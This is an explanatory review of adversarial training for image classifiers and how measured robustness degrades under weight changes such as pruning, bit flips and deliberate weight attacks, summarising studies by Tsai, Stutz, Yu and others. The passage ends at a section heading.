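# Adversarially trained networks under weight changes: when measured robustness does not last

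## What does a robustness score measure?

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks resist small, malicious changes to their inputs. The developer trains the network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause mistakes, instead of on ordinary inputs. Researchers then attack the trained network using images left out of training and measure the share it still classifies correctly, called its robust accuracy. This score describes the network only as it was when tested. Afterwards, people compress networks to fit smaller devices, retrain them for new tasks and run them on memory that makes errors. Each of these changes the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the score depends on.

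Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the image, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the list of all the trained numbers in the network, its weights (biases included). The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts $w$ to make a loss $L$ small over many labelled images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks.

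### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. Much larger random noise did less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read. Changes chosen against a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

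Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case" and attributed the weakness mainly to networks' linear response to their inputs. Theorists are still working on the reasons, recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

A robustness test needs a limit on how much the attacker can change an image. On CIFAR-10 the limit is usually 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. In symbols, the attacker picks a change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon = 8/255$, and succeeds if $f(x+\delta; w) \neq y$. The limit is a proxy for changes that a person can't see, and a score obtained under it does not measure robustness to rotations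 or to changes of 12/255.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: for this image and these weights, find the allowed change that does most harm. The outer minimum is the developer's, who wants weights for which even the worst change does little harm on average. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

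$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y; w))\big)$$

With a limit of 8, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can change to anything from 92 to 108. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 105, and computes the gradient, which shows for every colour value in the image at once whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. If it would raise the loss, the value goes up by the step size $\alpha$, here 2, to 107. If it would lower the loss, the value goes down to 103. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a value with little effect on the loss moves the full 2. Another upward step from 107 would reach 109, which is outside the range, so the projection $\Pi$ moves the value back to 108.

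Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps on each training image, then adjusted the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images. To support using PGD as a stand-in for the true maximum, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

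After ordinary training, the wide network they used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified test images (its clean accuracy). After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was lower, at 87.3%, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%.

TRADES, a widely used variant from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trades clean accuracy against robustness through one adjustable number, which sets how heavily training penalises a network for answering differently on an image and on its altered copy. The mathematics behind it is useful well beyond the method. Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts:

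$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of unmodified inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. Clean accuracy depends only on the natural error, so if a decision boundary comes within $\epsilon$ of more test images without crossing any of them, robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy stays the same. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy example in which a classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%.

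### What the attacks miss

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both unaltered and under a stated attack. This score can only overstate the network's true robustness, because the attack may miss alterations that would cause an error. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, with the same weights and the same limit on changes to the image.

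Those gaps are mild compared with the ones reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). PGD relies on the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can make PGD fail by spoiling the gradient, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking. Some contained an operation with no usable derivative, some added randomness that changed the gradient each time it was computed, and others chained so many computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly by substituting a smooth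 approximation for the operation, averaging over the randomness or rewriting the problem in other variables. They judged that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on masking, and its accuracy under attack was still 47%.

They also listed five warning signs, such as an attack that ignores gradients beating one that uses them, or an attacker with no limit on the change still failing on some images. Other researchers began using the signs as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the test does not prove that a defence is robust.

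The more practical answer to masking was a standard battery of unlike attacks. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that shrinks by itself when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which stays the same if all the logits grow by a common factor.
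- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, instead of the most harmful change within the limit.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. On 49 published models without random components, its combined score was below the originally reported figure in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-DLR. AutoAttack has since become the usual way to measure robustness, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score entries. RobustBench covered more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

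The second loss function is needed because a change to the weights can raise a measured score without making the network any harder to fool. Multiplying every logit by a large constant doesn't change the network's answers, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. Scaling up the weights of a linear last layer has this effect. Croce and Hein found a published model in roughly this state. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE alone and 40.22% under the full battery.

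Masking can also arise by accident. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed between runs.

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

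Anyone choosing between these two networks by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the one with half the robustness. Seven of ten runs at that setting showed the telltale gap between PGD and Square Attack, so this was not an isolated result. Single-step adversarial training, which uses less compute because it takes only one attack step per image, has a related failure. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) traces that failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that the network forms in place of real robustness.

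A certificate is a proof that no input change within a given radius alters the network's answer on a given input, so it doesn't depend on guesswork about attacks. Researchers obtain certificates by bounding the network's outputs or by averaging its answers over random noise. Attacks give an upper bound on the true share of robust inputs, and certificates give a lower bound. For one MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's tests, the upper bound from AutoAttack was 93.96% and the verified lower bound was 93.32%.

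### When the weights move

All of this assumes fixed weights $w$. The maximum in the training formula runs over $\delta$ only, AutoAttack tests one finished network, and a certificate is a proof about one function. Changing $w$ produces a new function, and none of the earlier results strictly applies to it.

After testing, a network's weights can change for ordinary reasons. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, and often does the same to the network's intermediate values. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. Fine-tuning resumes training on new data, usually for another task and often without adversarial examples. Memory faults flip stored bits, and one flipped bit in a floating-point weight can make the weight enormously larger. Someone with access to the file can also tamper with the weights. In *Formalizing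 Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) name both compression and attacks among the reasons for studying how sensitive networks are to such changes.

To compare these cases, researchers treat them as a perturbation $\nu$ added to the weights, within some budget. What matters most is whether the perturbation is random or worst-case. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured both. Write $R(w)$ for the robust loss, meaning the loss on adversarial examples. The harm from random perturbations is the average rise, and the harm from worst-case ones is the largest rise that a search can find:

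$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[R(w+\nu)\big] - R(w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\nu} R(w+\nu) - R(w)$$

Random and worst-case weight changes need very different budgets. Stutz and colleagues could let random perturbations grow to half the length of each layer's weight vector, but along directions chosen to do damage, the robust loss already climbed quickly at 0.5% of the weight vector's length. Szegedy and colleagues found the same imbalance in images. Rounding errors and stray bit flips are probably closer to the random case, since nobody picks their direction, while deliberate tampering is the worst case almost by definition. Fine-tuning fits neither description well because it moves the weights in a definite direction, chosen for a purpose unrelated to robustness.

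A budget can be absolute, the same number for every weight, or relative, a fraction of the size of a weight or a layer. Stutz and colleagues used a relative one, layer by layer:

$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\, \|w^{(l)}\|_2 \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives two reasons for preferring this form. First, weights differ in typical size from layer to layer, so a shift that is trivial in one layer may be large relative to the weights in another. Second, in networks built with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Under an absolute budget, these two equivalent networks would get different scores. Stutz and colleagues show how misleading a scale-dependent measure can be. The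 largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common gauge of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, was 1,990 for their baseline network. It fell to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, though the network's robustness did not change. Absolute budgets still suit some weight changes, such as rounding every weight to one common grid, which moves each weight by at most half a grid step, whatever its size.

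Some early studies perturbed a network's weights and then reused adversarial examples made for the original network. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, this severely underestimates the loss, because images tuned to fool the old weights are no longer the worst inputs for the new ones. The attack has to be rerun on every altered network. After quantization, it also has to handle rounding inside the network. Rounding has no useful derivative, so it can easily cause gradient masking.

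## Are adversarially trained networks more sensitive to weight changes?

Adversarial training prepares a network only for changes to its inputs, so it could make the network more sensitive to weight changes, less sensitive, or neither. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported that adversarially trained networks are at least as vulnerable to weight perturbations as ordinary ones. They warned that a good score against input attacks can give "a false sense of overall model robustness". They call resistance to changes in either the inputs or the weights alone "singular" robustness, and resistance to changes in both at once "non-singular" robustness.

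In most later tests, adversarially trained networks lose accuracy sooner. It is much less clear that adversarial training itself is the cause, because all of these comparisons lack controls that could change the conclusion.

### An attack on images and weights together

The test network reads MNIST digits through four fully connected layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, with ReLU and no biases. Tsai and colleagues trained one copy in the ordinary way and another adversarially, with an input limit of 0.09 on the 0–1 pixel scale. They then attacked both with a version of PGD that moves the image and the weights at the same time:

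$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_x}\big(x^{t} + 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad w^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_w}\big(w^{t} + 0.0005 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_w L)\big)$$

The limit on the weights is absolute. If $\epsilon_w = 0.01$, the attack can reach the limit in twenty steps. Whatever the limit, no weight can move by more than 0.05 in the full 100 steps. Tsai and colleagues do not state whether the attacker must use one altered set of weights for the whole test set or may choose new ones for each batch of images. Choosing new weights for each batch would make the attack much stronger, but someone tampering with a stored file could not do this.

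They present the results as contour plots of test accuracy, with the input limit on one axis and the weight limit on the other, and give no table of accuracies. From the plots they conclude that the adversarially trained network was less robust to weight perturbation than the standard one. A network trained against weight changes resisted input attacks only slightly better than the standard network.

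Let $A(\epsilon_x, \epsilon_w)$ be the accuracy when input changes are limited to $\epsilon_x$ and weight changes to $\epsilon_w$. Tsai and colleagues found that clean accuracy, $A(0, \epsilon_w)$, falls sooner as the weights change if the network was adversarially trained. They do not compare how fast clean accuracy and robust accuracy, $A(\epsilon_x, \epsilon_w)$ with $\epsilon_x > 0$, fall within one network, although their plots contain the numbers needed to do so. A faster fall in robust accuracy would be more worrying for anyone who relies on a robustness score, because measuring clean accuracy would not reveal the loss. Comparing how fast the adversarially trained and standard networks lose robust accuracy would not help much, since the standard network has little to lose. Also, unlike some other attacks on weights, theirs is not designed to preserve clean accuracy.

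### The error bound and the penalty built from it

A classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so Tsai and colleagues calculate how much the gap between two logits can change when an attacker alters inputs and weights within given limits.

Take a change to the second layer only, where each weight may move by $\epsilon_2$. A unit in that layer multiplies the first layer's outputs by its weights and adds up the results, so its sum can shift by at most $\epsilon_2$ times the total of those outputs, $\|z^1\|_1$. ReLU never enlarges a difference. The third layer can multiply the error by at most $\|W^3\|_\infty$, the largest total of absolute weights feeding any one of its units. The last layer turns what arrives into a change in the gap between classes $i$ and $j$:

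$$\text{shift in the gap} \;\le\; \epsilon_2\, \|z^1\|_1\, \|W^3\|_\infty\, \|W^4_{i} - W^4_{j}\|_1$$

Suppose the first layer's outputs add up to 20 and $\epsilon_2$ is 0.01. Each second-layer unit then shifts by at most 0.2. If the two remaining factors are 5 and 3, the gap between the logits can move by up to 3.

A change to the image adds a second source of error, and the two interact. The image error passes through weights that the attacker has also altered, so the second layer multiplies it by up to $\|W^2\|_\infty + d_2\epsilon_2$ instead of $\|W^2\|_\infty$, where $d_2$ is the number of weights feeding each unit. With every layer under attack, the bound takes the form

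$$f^{ij}_{\hat w}(\hat x) \;\le\; f^{ij}_{w}(x) + \tau^{ij} + \zeta^{ij}(x)$$

Here $f^{ij}$ is the logit of class $i$ minus that of class $j$, and the hats mark the altered weights and image. The term $\zeta$ covers the weight changes alone, and $\tau$ covers the image change as amplified by the altered layers:

$$\tau^{ij} = \epsilon_x \big(\|W^L_i - W^L_j\|_1 + 2 d_L \epsilon_L\big) \prod_{m=1}^{L-1} \big(\|W^m\|_\infty + d_m \epsilon_m\big)$$

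The bound is likely to be loose because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once, which real perturbations probably rarely produce. Tsai and colleagues use it as a training penalty. They add $\alpha \max \tau + \beta \max \zeta$ to the usual loss, taking each maximum over the wrong classes. In some runs they replace the $\tau$ term with ordinary adversarial training.

The workshop version of *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* summarizes each contour plot with one score, the area under the curve (AUC). A higher score means the network kept more of its accuracy across the range of attacks.

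| Training | Input limit in training | Penalties | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | none | 12.18 |
| "Weight perturb" | 0.01 | α = β = 0.25 | 15.07 |
| Adversarial | 0.09 | none | 20.37 |
| Adversarial with weight penalty | 0.08 | β = 0.0003 | 21.51 |
| Adversarial with weight penalty | 0.03 | β = 0.005 | 25.23 |
| Both penalties, no adversarial training | 0.3 | α = β = 0.02 | 17.74 |

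By this measure, adversarial training does far better than standard training. Nearly all of the plotted area includes some attack on the image, and there the adversarially trained network gains more than it loses to the weight changes. Adversarial training therefore made the network stronger against the joint attack overall, although it made the network weaker against weight changes alone.

The penalty's effect is harder to judge. Tsai and colleagues credit it with raising the score about 24% over plain adversarial training, from 20.37 to 25.23, but that network also trained with an input limit of 0.03 instead of 0.09, and either change could have helped. The fairer comparison is the network trained at 0.08, where a much smaller penalty raised the score by about 6%. The network with both penalties and no adversarial training scored 17.74, below plain adversarial training, although Tsai and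 colleagues write that all of their jointly robust networks clearly beat the rest. Their "weight perturb" network also doesn't isolate the effect of training against weight changes, because they gave it both penalties at equal strength.

### What the comparison does not control for

An absolute limit makes the result depend on weight size, as with the rescaled ReLU networks described earlier. Multiplying every weight in this four-layer network by 10 would not change its answers but would make it appear ten times as tolerant. Tsai and colleagues do not report weight sizes, but if adversarial training produces smaller or larger weights than standard training, part of the measured difference comes from weight size.

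*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) argues that adversarial training makes a one-layer model more sensitive to weight changes. It also describes filter normalization, which corrects for differences in weight size by scaling the random noise to the size of each filter, meaning each group of weights that a convolutional layer applies together. Whether one network appears more sensitive than another can depend on whether the changes are measured relative to the size of the weights. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), limiting every weight to at most 0.1 in size cut the error rate under 1% random bit errors from 30.58% to 9.8%, but the impact of the errors relative to the size of the weights was no smaller.

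Tsai and colleagues also did not match the networks' starting accuracy. They tuned each one to "reasonable accuracy" on unaltered images. They list the optimizer, learning rate and 300 training epochs for every network except the adversarially trained ones, so the two groups may differ in more than adversarial training.

The third missing control is the classification margin, the gap $f^{ij}_w(x)$ that the bound starts from. A network with smaller gaps between its logits will change its answers after a smaller disturbance, even if its weights pass on no more error than another network's. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) traces bit error robustness to cross-entropy training, which encourages confident answers and hence large logits. Adversarial training may well produce less confident answers, because the network has to fit harder images. Determining whether larger logit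 shifts or smaller starting gaps explain the sensitivity would require measuring the two separately. The distinction matters for choosing a repair, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a deployed network will keep working, since the accuracy is lost either way.

### Random faults and flipped bits

Before Tsai and colleagues' work, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) compared robust and ordinary networks under random damage in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and then set randomly chosen weights to zero. As the share of zeroed weights rose from 50% to 90%, the network's accuracy dropped by 26.93%, while a comparison network's dropped by 1.14%.

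The gap is large, but Duddu and colleagues had trained the comparison network with Tikhonov regularization, a penalty that curbs overfitting, rather than in the ordinary way. Its weights had a standard deviation of 0.032, compared with 0.125 for the TRADES network. Forcing a weight to zero changes it by its full size, so the same fault rate was a larger perturbation for the TRADES network. The drop was also counted from 50%, which leaves out the effect of the first half of the faults. To compare TRADES with ordinary training, Duddu and colleagues use an indirect measure, the difference between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 17.22 points for TRADES and 9.26 for ordinary training, but for a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the two were nearly equal, at 8.83 and 8.60.

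The bit-flip evidence comes from an appendix to *NeuralFuse* (2023), which studies networks on low-voltage chips, where memory errors are common. The appendix tests a robust network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs inputs and weights together, so one might have expected the network to handle bit flips well.

| CIFAR-10 network | No errors | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% of bits flipped |
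|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard | 92.6% | 70.1% (±11.6) | 38.9% (±12.4) |
| PreAct ResNet18, AWP | 89.7% | 63.2% (±8.7) | 23.0% (±9.3) |
| ResNet50, standard | 92.6% | 61.0% (±10.3) | 26.1% (±9.4) |

The AWP network did worse than the standard ResNet18, and its 2.9-point lower starting accuracy explains only a small part of the gap. But the two networks also differ in architecture (PreAct reorders the operations inside each block). The standard ResNet50 in the last row, which had no robust training, did about as badly as the AWP network, so architecture alone can produce a gap this large. Attributing the gap to robust training would require comparing networks with the same architecture, trained with and without it.

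*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It used the same small network, with three convolutional layers, for standard and adversarial training on MNIST, and forced up to 80% of the weights to zero. The adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates, and the gap became noticeable after 20% faults. The match is still imperfect, because the adversarially trained networks received five extra epochs. Results also varied widely between runs. At 40% faults, the unpruned adversarially trained network averaged 70.41% clean accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31.10 points. Dangarikar and Merkel treat the trend as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size.

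Their figures also give a rough look at the question that Tsai and colleagues left open, whether robust accuracy falls faster than clean accuracy. These are averages for adversarially trained networks, some of which they had pruned and retrained before adding the faults:

| Weights pruned | Clean accuracy, 0% → 40% faults | PGD accuracy, 0% → 40% faults |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.35% → 70.41% | 91.17% → 60.47% |
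| 40% | 98.32% → 93.60% | 91.26% → 81.07% |
| 80% | 98.33% → 72.36% | 89.59% → 54.82% |

At all five pruning levels tested, accuracy under PGD dropped roughly 3 to 9 points more than clean accuracy. Where pruning did heavy damage, most of the lost robust accuracy came from images that the network now misclassified even without an attack, since these also count as failures under attack. The 40% level, where clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points, was the only one where more than half of the loss came from images that the network still classified correctly without an attack. This result is at most a hint, because each setting had only five runs.

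### Larger networks

None of these comparisons found that robust training protects clean accuracy. None includes a transformer, and the largest adversarially trained network has 18 layers. There is also some evidence that training for robustness to weight changes can conflict with robustness to input attacks. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations during training improved robustness to input attacks, while large ones reduced it, and attributed the decline to limited capacity. If that is right, a bigger network might be able to learn both kinds of robustness.

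The numbers from Tsai and colleagues do not carry over directly to large networks. In their bound, a limit of 0.01 on the change to each weight adds $d_m\epsilon_m = 7.84$ to the factor for a layer with 784 input pixels, and would add about 41 for a layer with 4,096 inputs, so the same absolute limit permits a much larger disturbance in a wider network. The derivation also assumes a plain chain of layers whose activation function acts on one value at a time. Convolutions fit this assumption when written as matrices, but a transformer's attention layers would need a separate bound because they multiply quantities computed from the input by one another.

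## Can weights be changed so that accuracy stays but robustness goes?

The joint attack from Tsai and colleagues also lowers clean accuracy, so anyone who retests the network on ordinary images would notice the damage. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) looked for weight changes that this test would not reveal. In their most extreme result, changing each weight of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by at most 10% reduced its robust accuracy from 49% to 1% and raised its clean accuracy from 83% to 87%.

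Yu and colleagues call altered weights adversarial parameters if they are close to the original weights, keep clean accuracy almost the same, and make robustness much lower. They also prove that such weights exist under certain assumptions, but their experiments show more directly what an attacker could do to a working network.

### How the search works

The attacker needs the weights and some labelled images. Yu and colleagues used 500 images that the network already classified correctly. They must have measured the results on a wider set, because the unaltered networks would score 100% on those 500 images, and their reported scores are only 80% and 83%.

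Ideally, the attacker would maximise clean accuracy divided by robust accuracy. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the search uses losses instead. Write $C(w)$ for the loss on the unaltered images and $R(w)$ for the robust loss, which the attacker finds by running PGD on the same images. The search has two phases:

1. For a set number of steps, change the weights to raise $R(w)$, ignoring clean accuracy.
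2. For the remaining steps, change the weights to lower $C(w)/R(w)$.

Suppose the first phase ends with a clean loss of 0.6 and a robust loss of 3, a ratio of 0.2. The attacker can bring the ratio down to 0.15 by cutting the clean loss to 0.45 or by raising the robust loss to 4. The gradient shows how the search divides its effort between the two:

$$\nabla \frac{C}{R} = \frac{1}{R}\Big(\nabla C - \frac{C}{R}\,\nabla R\Big)$$

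With these numbers, $C/R$ is 0.2, so a small fall in the clean loss counts five times as much as an equal rise in the robust loss. The more damage the first phase does, the more the second phase resembles ordinary training on clean images.

The budget limits each weight's change to a percentage of its original value. At 10%, a weight of 0.50 can end up anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. After every step, the search moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge, so a weight that reaches 0.57 goes back to 0.55. A weight of zero can't move, and no weight can change sign. The attack also alters the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers.

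The preprint appears to contain two misprints that would affect a reimplementation of the method. The printed update adds the gradient, which would raise the ratio instead of lowering it. The projection returns a weight to its original value whenever the weight is inside the allowed range, which would undo most of the search.

### Scoring an attack

Yu and colleagues combine the two effects in one number, the adversarial rate. Let $q_{\mathrm{clean}}$ be the clean accuracy after the attack divided by the clean accuracy before it, and $q_{\mathrm{rob}}$ the same fraction for robust accuracy. Then

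$$\text{adversarial rate} = \min(q_{\mathrm{clean}}, 1)\,\big(1 - \min(q_{\mathrm{rob}}, 1)\big)$$

An attack that leaves clean accuracy intact and removes all robustness has a rate of 1. At the 10% budget, VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, went from 80% to 77% clean accuracy and from 45% to 8% robust accuracy, so the rate is $(77/80)(1 - 8/45) = 0.79$. Clean accuracy rose for ResNet-56, which has 56 layers, so the first factor is capped at 1 and the rate is $1 - 1/49 = 0.98$.

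A crude attack can also have a moderate rate. In one test, random damage cut VGG-19's clean accuracy to 67% and its robust accuracy to 23%, for a rate of 0.41. Yu and colleagues therefore count an attack as failed if clean accuracy drops below 90% of its original value. This threshold is lenient because it would allow VGG-19 to fall from 80% to 72%, and anyone who knew the original figure would notice that drop.

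### What the attack did to two networks

Yu and colleagues trained both networks adversarially and measured robust accuracy with PGD at the usual limit of 8/255. They also tried random weight changes under the same limits.

| Budget | VGG-19 clean, after search | VGG-19 robust, after search | VGG-19 robust, random changes | ResNet-56 clean, after search | ResNet-56 robust, after search | ResNet-56 robust, random changes |
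|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 45% | 45% | 83% | 49% | 48.5% |
| 2% | 78% | 38% | 39% | 84% | 39% | 48.0% |
| 4% | 77% | 30% | 37% | 85% | 27% | 48.0% |
| 6% | 76% | 22% | 36% | 86% | 14% | 47.5% |
| 8% | 76% | 10% | 35% | 87% | 6% | 46.6% |
| 10% | 77% | 8% | 34% | 87% | 1% | 45.5% |

Nearly all of the loss in robustness comes from a rise in boundary error, the share of images that a network classifies correctly until someone alters them slightly. At the 10% budget, VGG-19's natural error rose from 20% to 23%, while its boundary error rose from 35% to 69%. ResNet-56's natural error fell from 17% to 13%, while its boundary error rose from 34% to 86%.

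Random changes did much less harm, especially to ResNet-56, and Yu and colleagues conclude that adversarial parameters are sparse around the trained weights. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because the search can push every weight to the limit, while random changes spread evenly over the allowed range would move a weight by only half the limit on average. But the size of the changes can't explain the whole difference, since the search did more damage to both networks with a limit of 4% than random changes did with a limit of 10%.

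With a 2% budget, the search reduced VGG-19's robust accuracy only slightly more than random changes did, to 38% compared with 39%. It also lowered clean accuracy by two points, while the random changes didn't lower it at all. Yu and colleagues call the network "approximately safe" at budgets up to 2%. I am less confident that this is true of ResNet-56, which lost 10 points of robust accuracy at that budget.

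The small effect on VGG-19 is compatible with the rapid rise in robust loss that Stutz and colleagues found at a 0.5% budget. Their search did not have to preserve clean predictions, and average loss can rise a lot before many images change class.

Using PGD alone is less of a problem here than in tests of defences. PGD can only overstate robustness, so the true robust accuracy of the altered networks is at most 8% and 1%. The starting figures of 45% and 49% may be too high, so the real drop may have been somewhat smaller.

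As a second check, Yu and colleagues estimated each image's distance from the nearest decision boundary by dividing the gap between logits by how fast that gap changes with the pixels. The average distance fell from 0.0770 to 0.0143 for VGG-19 and from 0.0194 to 0.0044 for ResNet-56, which gives rates of 0.78 and 0.77. The estimate doesn't compare networks well. Before the attack, the average for ResNet-56 was a quarter of that for VGG-19, although ResNet-56 did better under PGD.

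Both networks are weak by current standards. RobustBench lists models with about 70% robust accuracy and 93% clean accuracy, including a much larger network trained with 50 million synthetic images. The 2022 preprint has no results for such networks, and its figures cover only PGD training and a PGD test. The later conference version, Yu, Wang and Gao's *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), claims more broadly that robustness falls significantly in commonly used networks trained with "various robust training methods" and tested with "various adversarial attack methods".

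### Is the network turning back into an ordinary one?

ResNet-56's clean accuracy rose from 83% to 87% as the budget grew. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' network, so a weight change that restores some clean accuracy and removes robustness could simply be undoing the adversarial training.

The search method makes this plausible, because its second phase is aimed mostly at lowering the clean loss. The network already classified all 500 images correctly, so the improvement must have carried over to other images to produce the gain.

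VGG-19 doesn't fit the explanation as well. Its clean accuracy fell by three points while its robustness collapsed, but a network reverting to an ordinarily trained one should have gained accuracy. Perhaps the first phase did damage that the second couldn't fully repair within the budget.

Repeating the search within the same 10% budget, but minimising only the clean loss, would help show whether the collapse depends on someone deliberately raising the robust loss. If robust accuracy still collapsed, ordinary retraining on clean images might do similar harm by accident. Yu and colleagues do not report such a control.

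### Swapping weights instead of adjusting them

Yu and colleagues also tried an attack that limits how many weights change, not how far each one moves. It picks two weights at random from the same matrix and swaps them if the gradients suggest that this will lower the search's loss. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ as the gradients for weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the condition is

$$(g_1 - g_2)(w_1 - w_2) > 0$$

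For example, if one weight is 0.3 with a gradient of 2 and another is −0.1 with a gradient of −1, lowering the first and raising the second would reduce the loss, and swapping them does both. The gradient is only reliable for small changes, so swapping very different values may not have the predicted effect.

Swapping only changes the order of the values in each matrix. Their average, spread and number of zeros stay the same, so checking those statistics would not reveal the swap.

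In ResNet-56, a search selected pairs of weights to swap in each of 10 matrices, with the number of pairs equal to 1% of the matrix's weights. These swaps cut robust accuracy from 49% to 26% and clean accuracy from 83% to 80%, while random swaps on the same scale left robust accuracy at 47.8%. With 30 matrices, the search cut robust accuracy to 9%, but clean accuracy fell to 72%. The preprint lists this result as a success with a rate of 0.71, although 72% is only 87% of the original clean accuracy, below the 90% that the preprint's own rule requires.

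VGG-19 responded differently. With swaps in 16 matrices, those chosen by the search left 74% clean accuracy and 22% robust accuracy, while random swaps left 57% and 19%. Random swaps were enough to remove the robustness, but the search preserved more of the clean accuracy.

The distance estimate did not reflect most of the harm to ResNet-56. After the swaps in 10 matrices, it had fallen only from 0.0194 to 0.0193, while PGD found adversarial examples for nearly half of the images that had previously withstood it. PGD's result is more trustworthy because each adversarial example it finds proves that the network makes an error.

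### Aiming at one class or one image

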